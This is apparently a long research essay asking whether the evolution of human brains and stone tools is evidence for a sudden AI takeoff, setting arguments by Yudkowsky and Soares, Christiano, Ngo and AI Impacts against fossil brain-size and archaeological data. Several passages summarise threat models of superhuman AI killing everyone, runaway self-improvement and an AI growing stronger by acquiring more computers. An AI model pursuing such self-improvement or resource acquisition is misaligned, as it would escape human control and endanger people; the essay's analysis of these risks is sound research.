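In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on why they expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that the changes in our lineage "weren't sudden". Our ancestors' brains grew slightly bigger and slightly better, one step at a time. Human and chimpanzee brains still have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The chief difference in gross anatomy is that our brains are three or four times larger. Since a little more of the same hardware took one species to the Moon, they conclude that intelligence probably has at least one threshold, even though the change was gradual.

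Their model is a nuclear chain reaction, which has the same kind of threshold as an epidemic. Each atom that splits can set off others, and the multiplication factor is the average number it sets off. In 2021 Yudkowsky compared factors of 0.999 and 1.001. If two piles with these factors start with a million neutrons each, then after 1,000 generations the first has about 370,000 and the second about 2.7 million. After 10,000 generations the first has about 45 and the second about 22 billion.

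Growth after a threshold can still be slow, however. The second pile grows less than threefold in 1,000 generations. In a reactor, that takes very little time because each generation of neutrons lasts a small fraction of a second. But if parents pass growing knowledge to their children, each generation lasts more than 20 years, and 1,000 generations take more than 20,000 years. So growth could have been very slow after a threshold in human evolution. AI systems may well improve through much faster cycles, but the evidence for that has to come from AI.

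It is also doubtful that the comparison reveals a threshold. Suppose that some ability increases tenfold with every doubling of brain size. A brain 3.5 times as large would then have about 64 times the ability, without any threshold. Data from two species are not enough to distinguish this smooth curve from a flat line with a step in it.

In his summary of Yudkowsky's case, Alexander adds a third living species, the rhesus monkey. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. (He also lists tool use among the things that humans suddenly acquired, but chimpanzees use tools too.) This is better evidence than the chimpanzee–human pair alone, because it compares two steps of similar size, and the extinction of the species in between doesn't alter either of them. It suggests that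 equal increases in brain size did not bring equal gains, but this is also true of the smooth curve. If ability increases tenfold with each doubling of neurons, a monkey with a score of 1 is followed by a chimpanzee with 100 and a human with 10,000, so the second step adds a hundred times as much as the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know which threshold our ancestors crossed. It might have been communication, a grasp of abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. So they can't tell how close an AI is to a similar point. Getting there might take only a model three or four times larger, or it might take a new design and a decade of research.

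Their own figures count somewhat against the first possibility. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about 1.8 trillion. That is more than a thousandfold increase, equivalent to repeating the proportional increase from chimpanzee to human brain size between five and six times. The gains were large, but in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares still wrote that progress had not taken AI "all the way". Parameters are not neurons, so this is only weak evidence against a threshold at a larger scale.

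They also say their main conclusion doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. They think AI will kill us whether it overtakes us quickly or slowly, and that a threshold would matter mostly because it would leave less time to react.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees quickly and, according to Alexander, admits that this is awkward for his position. He explains this by arguing that natural selection was not favouring the abilities in which humans now excel. A chimpanzee's success hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or adding to its group's knowledge. A small change to its brain might greatly improve those abilities and still fail to spread, because the animals carrying it would have few extra offspring.

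He gives two reasons why selection would fail to produce such a change. It can't favor a skill for its value to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, even if their group benefits a great deal. Once circumstances changed and these skills became advantageous, selection could improve them quickly because the easy improvements were still available. AI developers, in contrast, want useful systems from the start, so they are likely to adopt each easy improvement when they find it, and usefulness should rise more steadily.

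Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump can happen only in a company that had neglected an obvious way to make money, though it looks like a sudden leap in ability.

Christiano also puts a limit on how much anyone should learn from the comparison. Let *p* be the probability that someone would have assigned to his explanation before looking at apes and humans, assuming that intelligence improves smoothly. If the explanation is true, we should expect a fast human rise, so the chance of seeing one is at least *p* if intelligence improves smoothly. The chance is at most 1 if intelligence improves in jumps. By Bayes' theorem, the observation can multiply the odds in favour of jumps by at most 1/*p*.

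Someone who began by giving jumps a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) could end no higher than 43% (odds of 3 to 4) if *p* is one-third, and no higher than 83% if *p* is one-twentieth. Yudkowsky in effect responds that *p* is low. He writes that theories which excuse away a few inconvenient facts often have poor prior probabilities.

His main answer is that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. It came across a small change that made a mind far more general, so such changes exist and AI developers may come across one too. He concedes that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when people deliberately try to build general systems. He also thinks it very plausible that AI will first become general while it is still weaker than a human. This is a large concession, because it allows for something like an artificial *H. erectus*. He doubts only that such a system would last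 long enough, or that regulators would let it into enough industries, to double the world economy before something stronger arrived.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, another critique of Christiano, compares evolution to a walker taking small steps across a landscape where height represents intelligence. If the walker's height changes rapidly, it must have crossed a steep slope or a cliff, whatever it was looking for. A walker looking for height should meet more cliffs than one that isn't, because it always turns towards the steepest ascent. On this view, human evolution is still weak evidence for a sudden jump in AI, even if selection was favouring something other than intelligence.

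A reader replied that the rise in intelligence may not have been unusually steep. If selection did not favor general intelligence until the hominins, evolution had mostly drifted without progress toward it before then. Progress since could have been continuous, and fast only in comparison with that earlier drift. I think the reader's point is sound as far as it goes, but it needs evidence that selection for intelligence did begin late, and Christiano's essay doesn't supply any.

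### Choosing a clock

The same disagreement determines how people convert evolutionary time into AI time. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI systems. He called this an eyeblink in evolutionary time and suggested that the matching interval for AI might be a month, or possibly an hour.

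A reader of the exchange tried a similar conversion for *H. erectus*, which appeared about 2 million years ago. That is about 0.05% of the 3.77 billion or so years since life began. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which was about 65 years old at the time of the exchange, is about 12.6 days (the reader wrote "a little under twelve"). If AI followed the same proportional timeline as evolution, an AI at the level of *H. erectus* would appear less than two weeks before one at the level of modern humans.

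This calculation counts evolutionary time from the first living cell. Alexander counts from the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, when many of the main animal groups first appear as fossils, and finds that the stretch from chimpanzee to human corresponds to about one year of AI research. Someone who agrees with Christiano might count from the split from chimpanzees, or later. The table applies all three starting points to 65 years of AI research.

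| Evolution's clock starts | Last 10,000 years | Since *H. erectus* (2 million years) | Since the chimpanzee split (6.5 million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life, 3.77 billion years ago | 1.5 hours | 12.6 days | 41 days |
| Cambrian, 500 million years ago | 11 hours | 3 months | 10 months |
| Chimpanzee split, 6.5 million years ago | 5 weeks | 20 years | 65 years |

An artificial *H. erectus* would give between 12.6 days and 20 years of warning, although every row uses the same fossils and dates. The first row makes sense only if evolution had been working towards intelligence since the first cells, and the last only if that process began with the hominins. Years of AI research are also a poor unit, since developers now spend far more money and computing power in a year than they did in the 1950s. The conversion can't settle how long takeoff will last, because anyone who chooses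 a starting point for evolution has already assumed an answer.

### Breeding chimpanzees for culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo looks for a way to test Christiano's explanation by asking whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If natural selection merely neglected culture, breeding chimpanzees for it over a fairly short period should have large effects. But if culture is useless or out of reach until a species has nearly human abilities in other respects, the same breeding would achieve little.

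He thinks chimpanzees have good general skills, such as memory, and good social skills, such as reading emotions, but lack cultural skills, by which he means language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

- Selection did not favour cultural skills directly (45%). This is Christiano's explanation.
- Cultural skills are not very useful to a species whose other skills are below human level (40%).
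- Cultural skills are too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

Ngo thinks the last two would both support a fast takeoff, so his estimates lean slightly against Christiano, by 55% to 45%.

He supports the second explanation by citing work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy each other. If a skill passes from one learner to the next and each has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, the first failure comes at the tenth learner on average. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. A small improvement in copying can therefore make a skill last much longer. One of Ngo's readers objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. A group might be able to retain fishing long before it can retain house building, so the number of skills it can keep may rise smoothly even if each skill has its own threshold.

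Ngo also argues both sides of Christiano's explanation. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and listeners need some protection against lies, so selection may have trouble getting it started. But altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. On the other hand, he finds it quite plausible that chimpanzees would acquire useful cultural skills after several thousand years of strong artificial selection. He gives a 50% chance that the simple changes exist, which reflects only his uncertainty, since nobody can run the experiment.

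He also asks whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful, and puts the probability at only 30%. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Training also determines most of the details of a modern AI system's design, so developers often don't understand which features make it work. They may have to train it on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to others, much as evolution selected for survival but also produced the ability to do mathematics. If a new idea becomes more useful as computing power grows, discovering it late would also cause a bigger jump than discovering it early.

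One reader pointed out that Christiano's reply seems to work only if the answer to both questions is yes. If the answers are independent, the chance of that is 50% times 30%, or 15%, so the reply would have an 85% chance of failing. The reader asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that each further level of argument adds doubt about whether the argument is about the right question.

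Another reader rejected the idea that evolution had overlooked anything. A student who has spent years on physics may pick up abstract algebra very quickly when physics requires it. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a jump, but only because the student had been trying to learn physics. This reader thought developers' cleverness matters less than their goal, which is to build useful systems. That is a good defence of Christiano's logic, but it doesn't fully answer Ngo's worry about training, because developers can want a useful system and still train it on something else.

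### Steps that can happen only once

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the history of technology. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Discontinuities equal to more than about ten years of progress at the earlier rate were rare. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. It also considered whether human evolution is a reason to expect a discontinuity in AI, and judged the argument weak.

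Its first objection is close to Christiano's. Evolution favoured the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard it is unclear that humans surpass earlier hominins by more than those hominins surpassed other animals. AI Impacts suggests that if selection had favoured human-like success instead, it could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. The small-brained hominins *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* are an obvious place to look for something similar.

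The second objection is that human success may owe more to groups than to individuals, through innovations such as language. The third, which concerns brain size, is that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using as much of it as they can afford, leaving little room for a sudden jump. This seems right for hardware that developers know how to use, but a new design could still suddenly make better use of that hardware.

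AI Impacts deliberately leaves out discontinuities in which a quantity goes from zero to any positive number. Such a step is infinitely large compared with earlier progress, and it happens once for everything that is ever invented. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is largely of this kind, because humans have symbolic language and cumulative technological innovation, while chimpanzees in effect have neither. A species can go from none to some only once, so in his view AI can't repeat the step relative to humans.

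Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. They write that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. They think something else might, such as better long-term memory or the ability to build smarter AIs.

Vinding's "zero to one" description fits living chimpanzees and humans well, but it may fit the history of our ancestors less well. Alexander thinks the extinct *H. erectus* probably had language but no mathematics. If so, our ancestors went from no language to full language through stages that no living animal represents.

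One version of the argument compares evolution with learning. Evolution built human brains, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution had supplied them. Training might likewise build something inside an AI system that improves faster than the training process can improve it. Quintin Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. This version depends on whether AI training and human learning are alike, not on a gap between living species, so the extinction of other human species doesn't affect it.

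Each side has given some ground. *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), which defends sudden takeoff, concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. The exceptions offered include wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, neither of which had attracted nearly as much investment as AI. In a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* that seems to be his, Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at 40–50%, up from 30% when he wrote his essay. The 2021 exchange persuaded Alexander that the chimpanzee analogy deserves little weight.

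AI Impacts lists findings that would make the argument compelling. One is that individual humans, without help from their culture, are radically better than apes at something evolution was plausibly favouring. Another is that this individual ability, and not the sharing of innovations, explains human success. The group also asks how particular skills vary quantitatively with brain size. Fossil skulls add intermediate brain sizes to that comparison, which living apes and humans cover only at the two ends.

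## Brain size in the extinct species

Brain volume is the only trait with an obvious bearing on ability that researchers can measure in chimpanzees, living people and most extinct hominins. Because the brain rots, they measure the skull cavity that held it, which keeps its size. Anatomists used to make a cast of the cavity and measure how much water it displaced, but now they mostly calculate the volume from CT scans. The two methods gave 870 and 959 millilitres (ml) for one skull from Ngawi on Java. However, Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, think that damage to a fossil usually affects the estimate more than the choice of method does.

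The table uses their figures. They listed the Harbin skull as a possible *H. heidelbergensis*, but proteins and DNA from the skull have since linked it to the Denisovans.

| Species | Average (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 405 | – | – |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 360–370 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *A. africanus* | 461 | 400–560 | 9 |
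| *Paranthropus boisei* | 508 | 475–545 | 6 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| Dmanisi hominins (Georgia) | 640 | 546–775 | 5 |
| *H. rudolfensis* | 788 | 752–825 | 2 |
| *H. ergaster* (early African *H. erectus*) | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *H. erectus* (Java and China) | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *H. heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| Denisovans (Harbin) | 1,420 | – | 1 |
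| *H. floresiensis* | 426 | – | 1 |
| *H. naledi* | 512 | 465–560 | 2 |
| *H. sapiens*, Ice Age | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *H. sapiens*, today | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | Over 500 |

Most of these samples are tiny, so one new skull could shift an average noticeably. The lower limit for living people also looks too high, because a sample of over 500 with an average of 1,330 ml ought to include many people below 1,250.

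### The gap with the extinct species restored

With living species only, there are two averages and one gap: 1,330 − 405 = 925 ml.

Eleven extinct species in the table have average brain sizes between those of chimpanzees and humans. From smallest to largest, the averages are 405 (chimpanzees), 426, 446, 461, 508, 512, 609, 640, 788, 825, 959, 1,227 and 1,330 ml (humans). Including the extinct species reduces the largest gap from 925 ml to 268 ml, between *H. erectus* and *H. heidelbergensis*. That is 29% of the range, which is unremarkable, since the expected largest gap would be 26% if eleven species were scattered at random. The average for *H. heidelbergensis* is only 28% larger than that for *H. erectus*, while a human brain is 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's.

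Even 268 ml is probably too high for the largest gap. Tattersall and colleagues give averages for individual sites in Java and China that combine to about 1,029 ml over 19 skulls, well above the 959 ml in their table. The table supposedly includes the large, late skulls from Ngandong on Java, but the biggest of those (1,231 ml) exceeds the table's maximum, so some of them seem to be missing. With an average of 1,029 ml for *H. erectus*, the largest gap falls to 204 ml and lies between *H. ergaster* and *H. erectus*.

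The result also depends on whether researchers group varied fossils into a few species, as lumpers do, or recognise many, as splitters do. In 1950 the ornithologist Ernst Mayr, the most influential lumper, reduced the whole hominin record to three species in a single line, as Tattersall (2023) recounts in *Let Sleeping Syntheses Lie*. One of the three was *H. sapiens*, so only two averages lie between chimpanzees and living people, which makes a wide gap unavoidable. Splitting narrows the gaps. Tattersall and colleagues think the Ngandong people may have been a separate species, and their average of 1,148 ml would fall inside what is otherwise a wide gap.

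| Species counted | Largest gap | Share of range |
|---|---|---|
| Living species only | 925 ml | 100% |
| Mayr's three species | 568 ml | 61% |
| All in the first table | 268 ml | 29% |
| The same, with 1,029 ml for *H. erectus* | 204 ml | 22% |
| The same, with Ngandong as a separate species | 174 ml | 19% |

(The second row uses *A. africanus*, Asian *H. erectus* at 1,029 ml and living people for Mayr's three species.)

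These species did not all live at once, however. Around 110,000 years ago, the known brain sizes would have been those of chimpanzees (405 ml), *H. floresiensis* (426), late *H. erectus* (1,148), Neanderthals (1,415), Denisovans (1,420) and *H. sapiens* (1,499). The largest gap, between *H. floresiensis* and *H. erectus*, was 722 ml, or 66% of the range at the time. Our ancestors' brains were close in size to those of Neanderthals and Denisovans, but there was still a wide gap further down the range. That gap closes only when species from different periods are included, so researchers need the fossils' dates to tell whether brains grew gradually or in steps.

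### Gradual growth or steps

Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, studied skulls from between 3.2 and 0.5 million years ago. Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years* gives the sample as 94 fossils. The researchers used logarithms of brain volume, so that a doubling counts the same at any size, and averaged the values within 200,000-year periods. They compared six statistical models, including a random walk, stasis (variation around a fixed average) and stasis followed by growth. Gradual growth fitted best by a wide margin and accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. In their gradual model, brain size changes randomly from one period to the next but increases on average, so uneven growth can still count as gradual.

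Average brain size across all hominins can rise because brains grow within a lineage, because a large-brained species appears, or because a small-brained one disappears. Du and colleagues attributed 88% of the increase to growth within lineages when they grouped the fossils into few lineages, and 64% when they split them into more. The estimates differ because the difference between early small skulls and late large ones counts as growth within a species only if the skulls are assigned to one species. The arrival of *Homo* and the loss of *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* also mattered at certain times.

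They also asked whether natural selection of ordinary strength could have produced the growth. Over *t* generations, selection multiplies a trait by

(1 + *eβ*)ᵗ,

where *β* is the strength of selection and *e* measures how readily the trait responds. They took *β* = 0.28 from studies of living species and *e* = 0.00006 from modern human brains. In 300,000 years, or about 11,110 generations of 27 years, brains should grow by a factor of 1.2. Growth within lineages was slower than this in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Du and colleagues infer that bursts of selection alternated with standstills or random drift, each too brief to show up in the fossil record.

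At the rate given by the formula, an *A. afarensis* brain would reach the size of ours in about 1.8 million years. Most *A. afarensis* lived more than three million years ago, so brains could have grown to our size without an exceptional burst. The formula can't rule out a short burst, and it doesn't cover changes in how brains were organised.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used a larger sample of 285 skulls spanning about seven million years and accounted for body mass. To allow for uncertainty, they built 1,000 versions of the data, varying the dates, the body masses and the species assigned to doubtful fossils, and paired them with 1,000 possible family trees. They split each skull's date into two parts: the average date of its species, and how much earlier or later than that average the skull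 was. Within species, later skulls had larger brains, and brain size grew faster in more recent species. Differences in brain size between species followed body mass, with no significant effect of date.

The result held when they merged *H. ergaster*, the Dmanisi hominins and *H. erectus*, and when they merged *H. habilis* with *H. rudolfensis*. The body mass data are the weakest part of the analysis, because 184 of the skulls had no estimate and received a value drawn from others of their species. A second method of filling in those values gave the same result. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) had also found that brain size relative to body size grew at an accelerating rate.

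Other researchers see plateaus in brain size. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies and grouped the skulls into 100,000-year periods. He found little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change again until 0.7 million, and growth again until about 10,000 years ago. If all the net growth took place in the two growth phases, brains grew about 2.7 times as fast during them as they did on average over the whole period. Even so, each growth phase lasted at least 500,000 years, or more than 18,000 generations.

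Tattersall and colleagues go further and argue that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species. They see no consistent increase in brain size among African skulls between two million and 900,000 years ago, then a leap with *H. heidelbergensis*. But they compare averages without a statistical test, and an apparent leap between two poorly sampled species may be gradual growth missing from the fossil record. Their doubts about classification also apply to Püschel and colleagues, who could shuffle skulls only among species already proposed.

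Gradual growth in brain size is compatible with plateaus. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, point out that a weak but persistent trend looks like noise over short intervals and becomes visible only over long ones. They accept the evidence for growth within lineages but find it unusual that the growth lasted so long. In a survey of 251 sequences of fossil traits, sustained change in one direction was the best description of only 5%.

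Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, dispute the cause of the growth. They measured the shape and size of the braincase in fossil and recent *Homo* and tested six evolutionary models. For the main change in shape on the line to *H. sapiens*, random drift received 96% of the statistical support and gradual selection in one direction less than 4%. For overall size, stasis received 84%, even though skulls clearly became larger between early *Homo* and *H. heidelbergensis*, so the test probably has little power. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that the line contained only six groups and that the method penalises complicated models. Their result is a reason to doubt steady selection for larger brains, but it doesn't show that the growth was sudden.

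Brains seem to have hardly grown in the first three million years of the human line, unlike in its second half. *Sahelanthropus*, about seven million years old, had a smaller brain than the average chimpanzee. So did *Ardipithecus ramidus*, at 300 to 350 ml, and *Australopithecus anamensis* still had only about 370 ml some four million years ago. This evidence comes from one skull per species, but it gives some support to Christiano's explanation of the fast human rise, which requires selection for intelligence to have begun late.

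### Where brain size misleads

Two of the smallest brains in the table are also among the most recent. *H. naledi* lived around 300,000 years ago, when *H. sapiens* already existed, and its brain was about the size of a *Paranthropus* brain. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a wider range for *H. naledi* than the table does, up to 610 ml. *H. floresiensis* lived well within the last 100,000 years and had a brain barely larger than a chimpanzee's, but it stood only about a metre tall, so its brain was not as small for its body as the volume suggests.

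Tattersall and colleagues think both species kept the small brains of their distant ancestors and that neither belongs in *Homo*. If *H. floresiensis* instead descended from *H. erectus* on Java, its brain shrank by about half. Either way, selection did not favour larger brains everywhere, and small-brained hominins could survive for a very long time. AI Impacts had suggested that selection for human-like success might have produced a somewhat less capable human with a chimpanzee-sized brain. The skulls confirm that some late hominins had brains of that size, but only tools and other remains can show how capable they were.

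Neanderthal brains averaged 1,415 ml, more than those of people today, and ten late Neanderthals averaged 1,567 ml. By brain size, then, Neanderthals do not fall between apes and modern humans. The brains of *H. sapiens* have shrunk by 11%, from 1,499 ml in the Ice Age sample to 1,330 ml now. Farming, writing and science all arrived late in our species' history, so the greatest growth in human achievements did not require a growing brain.

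Brain volume doesn't measure how many neurons a brain contains, how they connect, or how large the body is. Body size is unknown for most fossil skulls, and a cast of the inside of the skull can't show the number or wiring of the neurons. A closely spaced series of volumes therefore makes an abrupt change in brain size unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an abrupt change in what brains could do.

### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

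In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the growth in brain size as evidence about whether an AI could keep turning gains in intelligence into further gains, or whether the returns would soon run out. The argument relies on how brains changed between early hominins and us, so the extinction of the species in between does not weaken it.

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. That energy could instead go to the immune system or muscles, so natural selection should settle on a balance where an extra unit of energy adds about the same to reproductive success in each use. A mutation might then improve the brain's wiring so that it can do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If extra thinking adds little to reproductive success, or extra neurons add little to thinking, the brain should shrink and save the energy. Hominin brains grew instead, and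 Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. He compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

Announcing the report in *New report*, he wrote that brain growth is evidence of "increasing marginal fitness returns on brain size", not a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size. The fitness return depends on how much a larger brain improves thinking and how much that improvement helps reproduction. He also noted that difficult births may have limited head size, and that returns may have levelled off recently.

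The argument assumes that better wiring caused the growth. A small model shows why this matters. Suppose a brain of size *B* and efficiency *e* brings a benefit of *a* log(*eB*), where *a* is how much thinking is worth to the animal, and costs *cB* in energy. The benefit rises more and more slowly as the brain grows. Selection favours the size at which a little more brain brings as much benefit as it costs:

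*a*/*B* = *c*, so *B* = *a*/*c*.

Efficiency cancels out, so better wiring makes this animal cleverer without changing the size of its brain. Better wiring would shrink the brain if returns diminished faster than a logarithm, and enlarge it if they diminished more slowly. So if better wiring caused the growth, Yudkowsky is right that returns were not steeply diminishing. But in the same model, the brain becomes four times larger if energy becomes four times easier to obtain. Growth from that cause would be compatible with the steeply diminishing returns that he wants to rule out.

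Easier access to energy is a serious alternative explanation for brain growth. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that meat and cooking may have relaxed limits that had kept brains small. The expensive tissue hypothesis, one of many explanations that Ben‐Dor and Barkai classify, holds that a smaller gut freed energy for the brain. Ben‐Dor and Barkai treat energy mainly as explaining how a large brain became possible, which leaves open what it was useful for. Many explanations presented as rivals are therefore compatible, but Yudkowsky's inference still depends on how much of the growth each explains.

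The extra energy from a better diet may have been necessary for brain growth, but the timing counts against diet as the whole explanation. According to Tattersall and colleagues, australopiths were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, which should have improved their diet, yet their brains did not grow. *A. garhi*, whose remains are probably associated with butchered bones, had a 450 ml brain, almost the same as the average for the older *A. afarensis*. Yudkowsky could also reply that food that was easier to get would also have supported more muscle or more offspring, so something must explain why so much of the energy went to the brain.

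*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) offers an explanation that would undermine the argument more thoroughly. In its mathematical model, brains expand to human size without direct selection for brain size. Selection instead favours ovarian follicles that mature late in development, and brains grow because their size is genetically correlated with these follicles. If that happened, the growth does not show how useful larger brains were. The model reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species, but that shows only that such a process could have produced them. The correlation also arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what looks like cumulative culture.

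The recent shrinkage is a further problem. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that symbolic thought allowed *H. sapiens* to think better with less brain tissue, so large brains became a waste of energy. This is speculative, but it closely matches the case Yudkowsky describes, in which a more efficient brain shrinks because extra tissue is no longer worth maintaining. If they are right, his own reasoning implies that returns to brain size were diminishing steeply during the period when human technology advanced fastest.

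One of Yudkowsky's conclusions holds despite all these objections, because it depends only on the brain sizes of *Australopithecus* and *H. sapiens*. Going from the first to the second took about three times as much brain, not a hundred times as much, along with whatever improvements there were in wiring. This counts against the view that each modest gain in intelligence must require a huge increase in hardware, and he infers that an AI might make large gains simply by acquiring more existing computers. He also thinks that enough extra computing power could set off runaway self-improvement, but he sees very little way to estimate how likely that is.

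His 2013 report is somewhat at odds with the case that he and Soares made in 2025. They inferred a threshold from how far our species had come with a few times more of much the same hardware. In 2013 he wrote that the fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees "tells us very little", because the two almost certainly differed mostly in their algorithms.

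## Tools, fire and the effects of earlier humans on the world

Stone tools and traces of fire are the best evidence of what extinct human species could do, because they show abilities more directly than the brain size measured from a skull. Chipped stone is also the only technology with a record covering most of the last 3.3 million years. However, this evidence leaves out everything that people did without stone tools or fire.

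### From sharp flakes to glued handles

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes sharp flakes more than 10 centimetres long and stones suitable for pounding, which their makers probably used to get or prepare food. Archaeologists usually attribute the tools to *Kenyanthropus platyops*, a hominin found nearby, or to *Australopithecus afarensis*.

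The next tools are called Oldowan. Their makers held a stone, the core, in one hand and struck sharp flakes off it with a hammerstone. The oldest come from Nyayanga in Kenya and are about 2.9 million years old. Excavators found *Paranthropus* teeth with them, so our own genus may not have been the only toolmaker. At Gona in Ethiopia, around 2.6 million years ago, toolmakers chose good stone from river gravels and partly worked it before carrying it elsewhere.

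From about 1.75 million years ago, *H. erectus* made handaxes by flaking a large piece of stone on both faces until it had a long cutting edge. Archaeologists call this technology Acheulean. Handaxes stayed in use for more than 50,000 generations, until roughly 300,000 years ago. No modern technology has changed so little for so long, which has made many archaeologists doubt that handaxe makers learned as we do.

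However, a long period without change in stone tools is weak evidence about how clever the toolmakers were, because there are other possible explanations. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, points out that "Acheulean" is a loosely defined label that covers varied collections of tools. He also argues that a group of good learners can reach a plateau, because each extra step makes a technique harder to teach, and a species with a short childhood may not have time to learn a longer one. Key suggests that accurate copying could have kept the designs stable.

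Later toolmakers shaped the core first, so that a single blow would remove a flake of the size and form they wanted. The best-known way of doing this is the Levallois method. People also began hafting, or fixing stone points and blades to handles. They had to make the parts separately and then join them, sometimes with glue. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes hafting as extremely difficult to learn by watching alone.

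The dates in the table, except those for fire-making, come from Key and from Colagè and d'Errico's *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025).

| Years ago | Oldest firm evidence of |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Flaked stone (Lomekwi) |
| 2.9 million | Oldowan flakes |
| 1.75 million | Acheulean handaxes |
| 1.5 million | Regular manufacture of bone tools |
| 900,000 | Cores prepared for large flakes (Victoria West, South Africa) |
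| 780,000 | Use of fire |
| 500,000 | Simple hafting |
| 400,000 | Levallois flakes, wooden spears, fire-making |
| 200,000 | Hafted tools with several parts |
| 180,000 | Glue |

Most of these techniques are probably older than their oldest finds. Wide gaps between the dates of the earliest known sites suggest that more sites remain undiscovered. Key uses these gaps to estimate when a technique began, and he puts the origin of flaked stone at about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before Lomekwi.

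Colagè and d’Errico list 103 innovations from the Palaeolithic (the Old Stone Age), with the earliest firm date for each. Sorting their list by date gives a rough measure of how quickly new techniques and habits appeared.

| Period | New entries | Per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 600,000 years ago | 18 | 0.7 |
| 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 22 | 5.5 |
| Last 200,000 years | 63 | 32 |

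The pace increased roughly eightfold between the first period and the second, and almost sixfold between the second and the third. These ratios exaggerate the change, because old organic materials have mostly vanished and the list divides recent innovations more finely. For example, it has separate entries for painting in one colour and in several, but only one for all Acheulean handaxes. Still, there were two successive increases, so the list doesn't suggest that everything changed at once.

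### What apes do with sticks and stones

Some living apes use tools that take several steps to make. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, fish for termites with sticks that they fray into brushes. Paige counts six steps in making and maintaining the brush, including biting the stick to length and splitting it. A young chimpanzee can maintain the brush at two or three years old and make one at about four. Few chimpanzees master the whole sequence, which includes piercing the termite nest with a second tool, and those that do master it between the ages of four and ten.

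No wild ape is known to strike flakes and cut with them. In the 1990s researchers taught a captive bonobo called Kanzi to make stone flakes and use them to cut a cord to reach food, though he flaked stone with less control than the toolmakers at Gona. The experiment shows that an ape can learn the basic idea when humans demonstrate it and supply the stone, but leaves open whether apes would invent flaking or pass it on in the wild.

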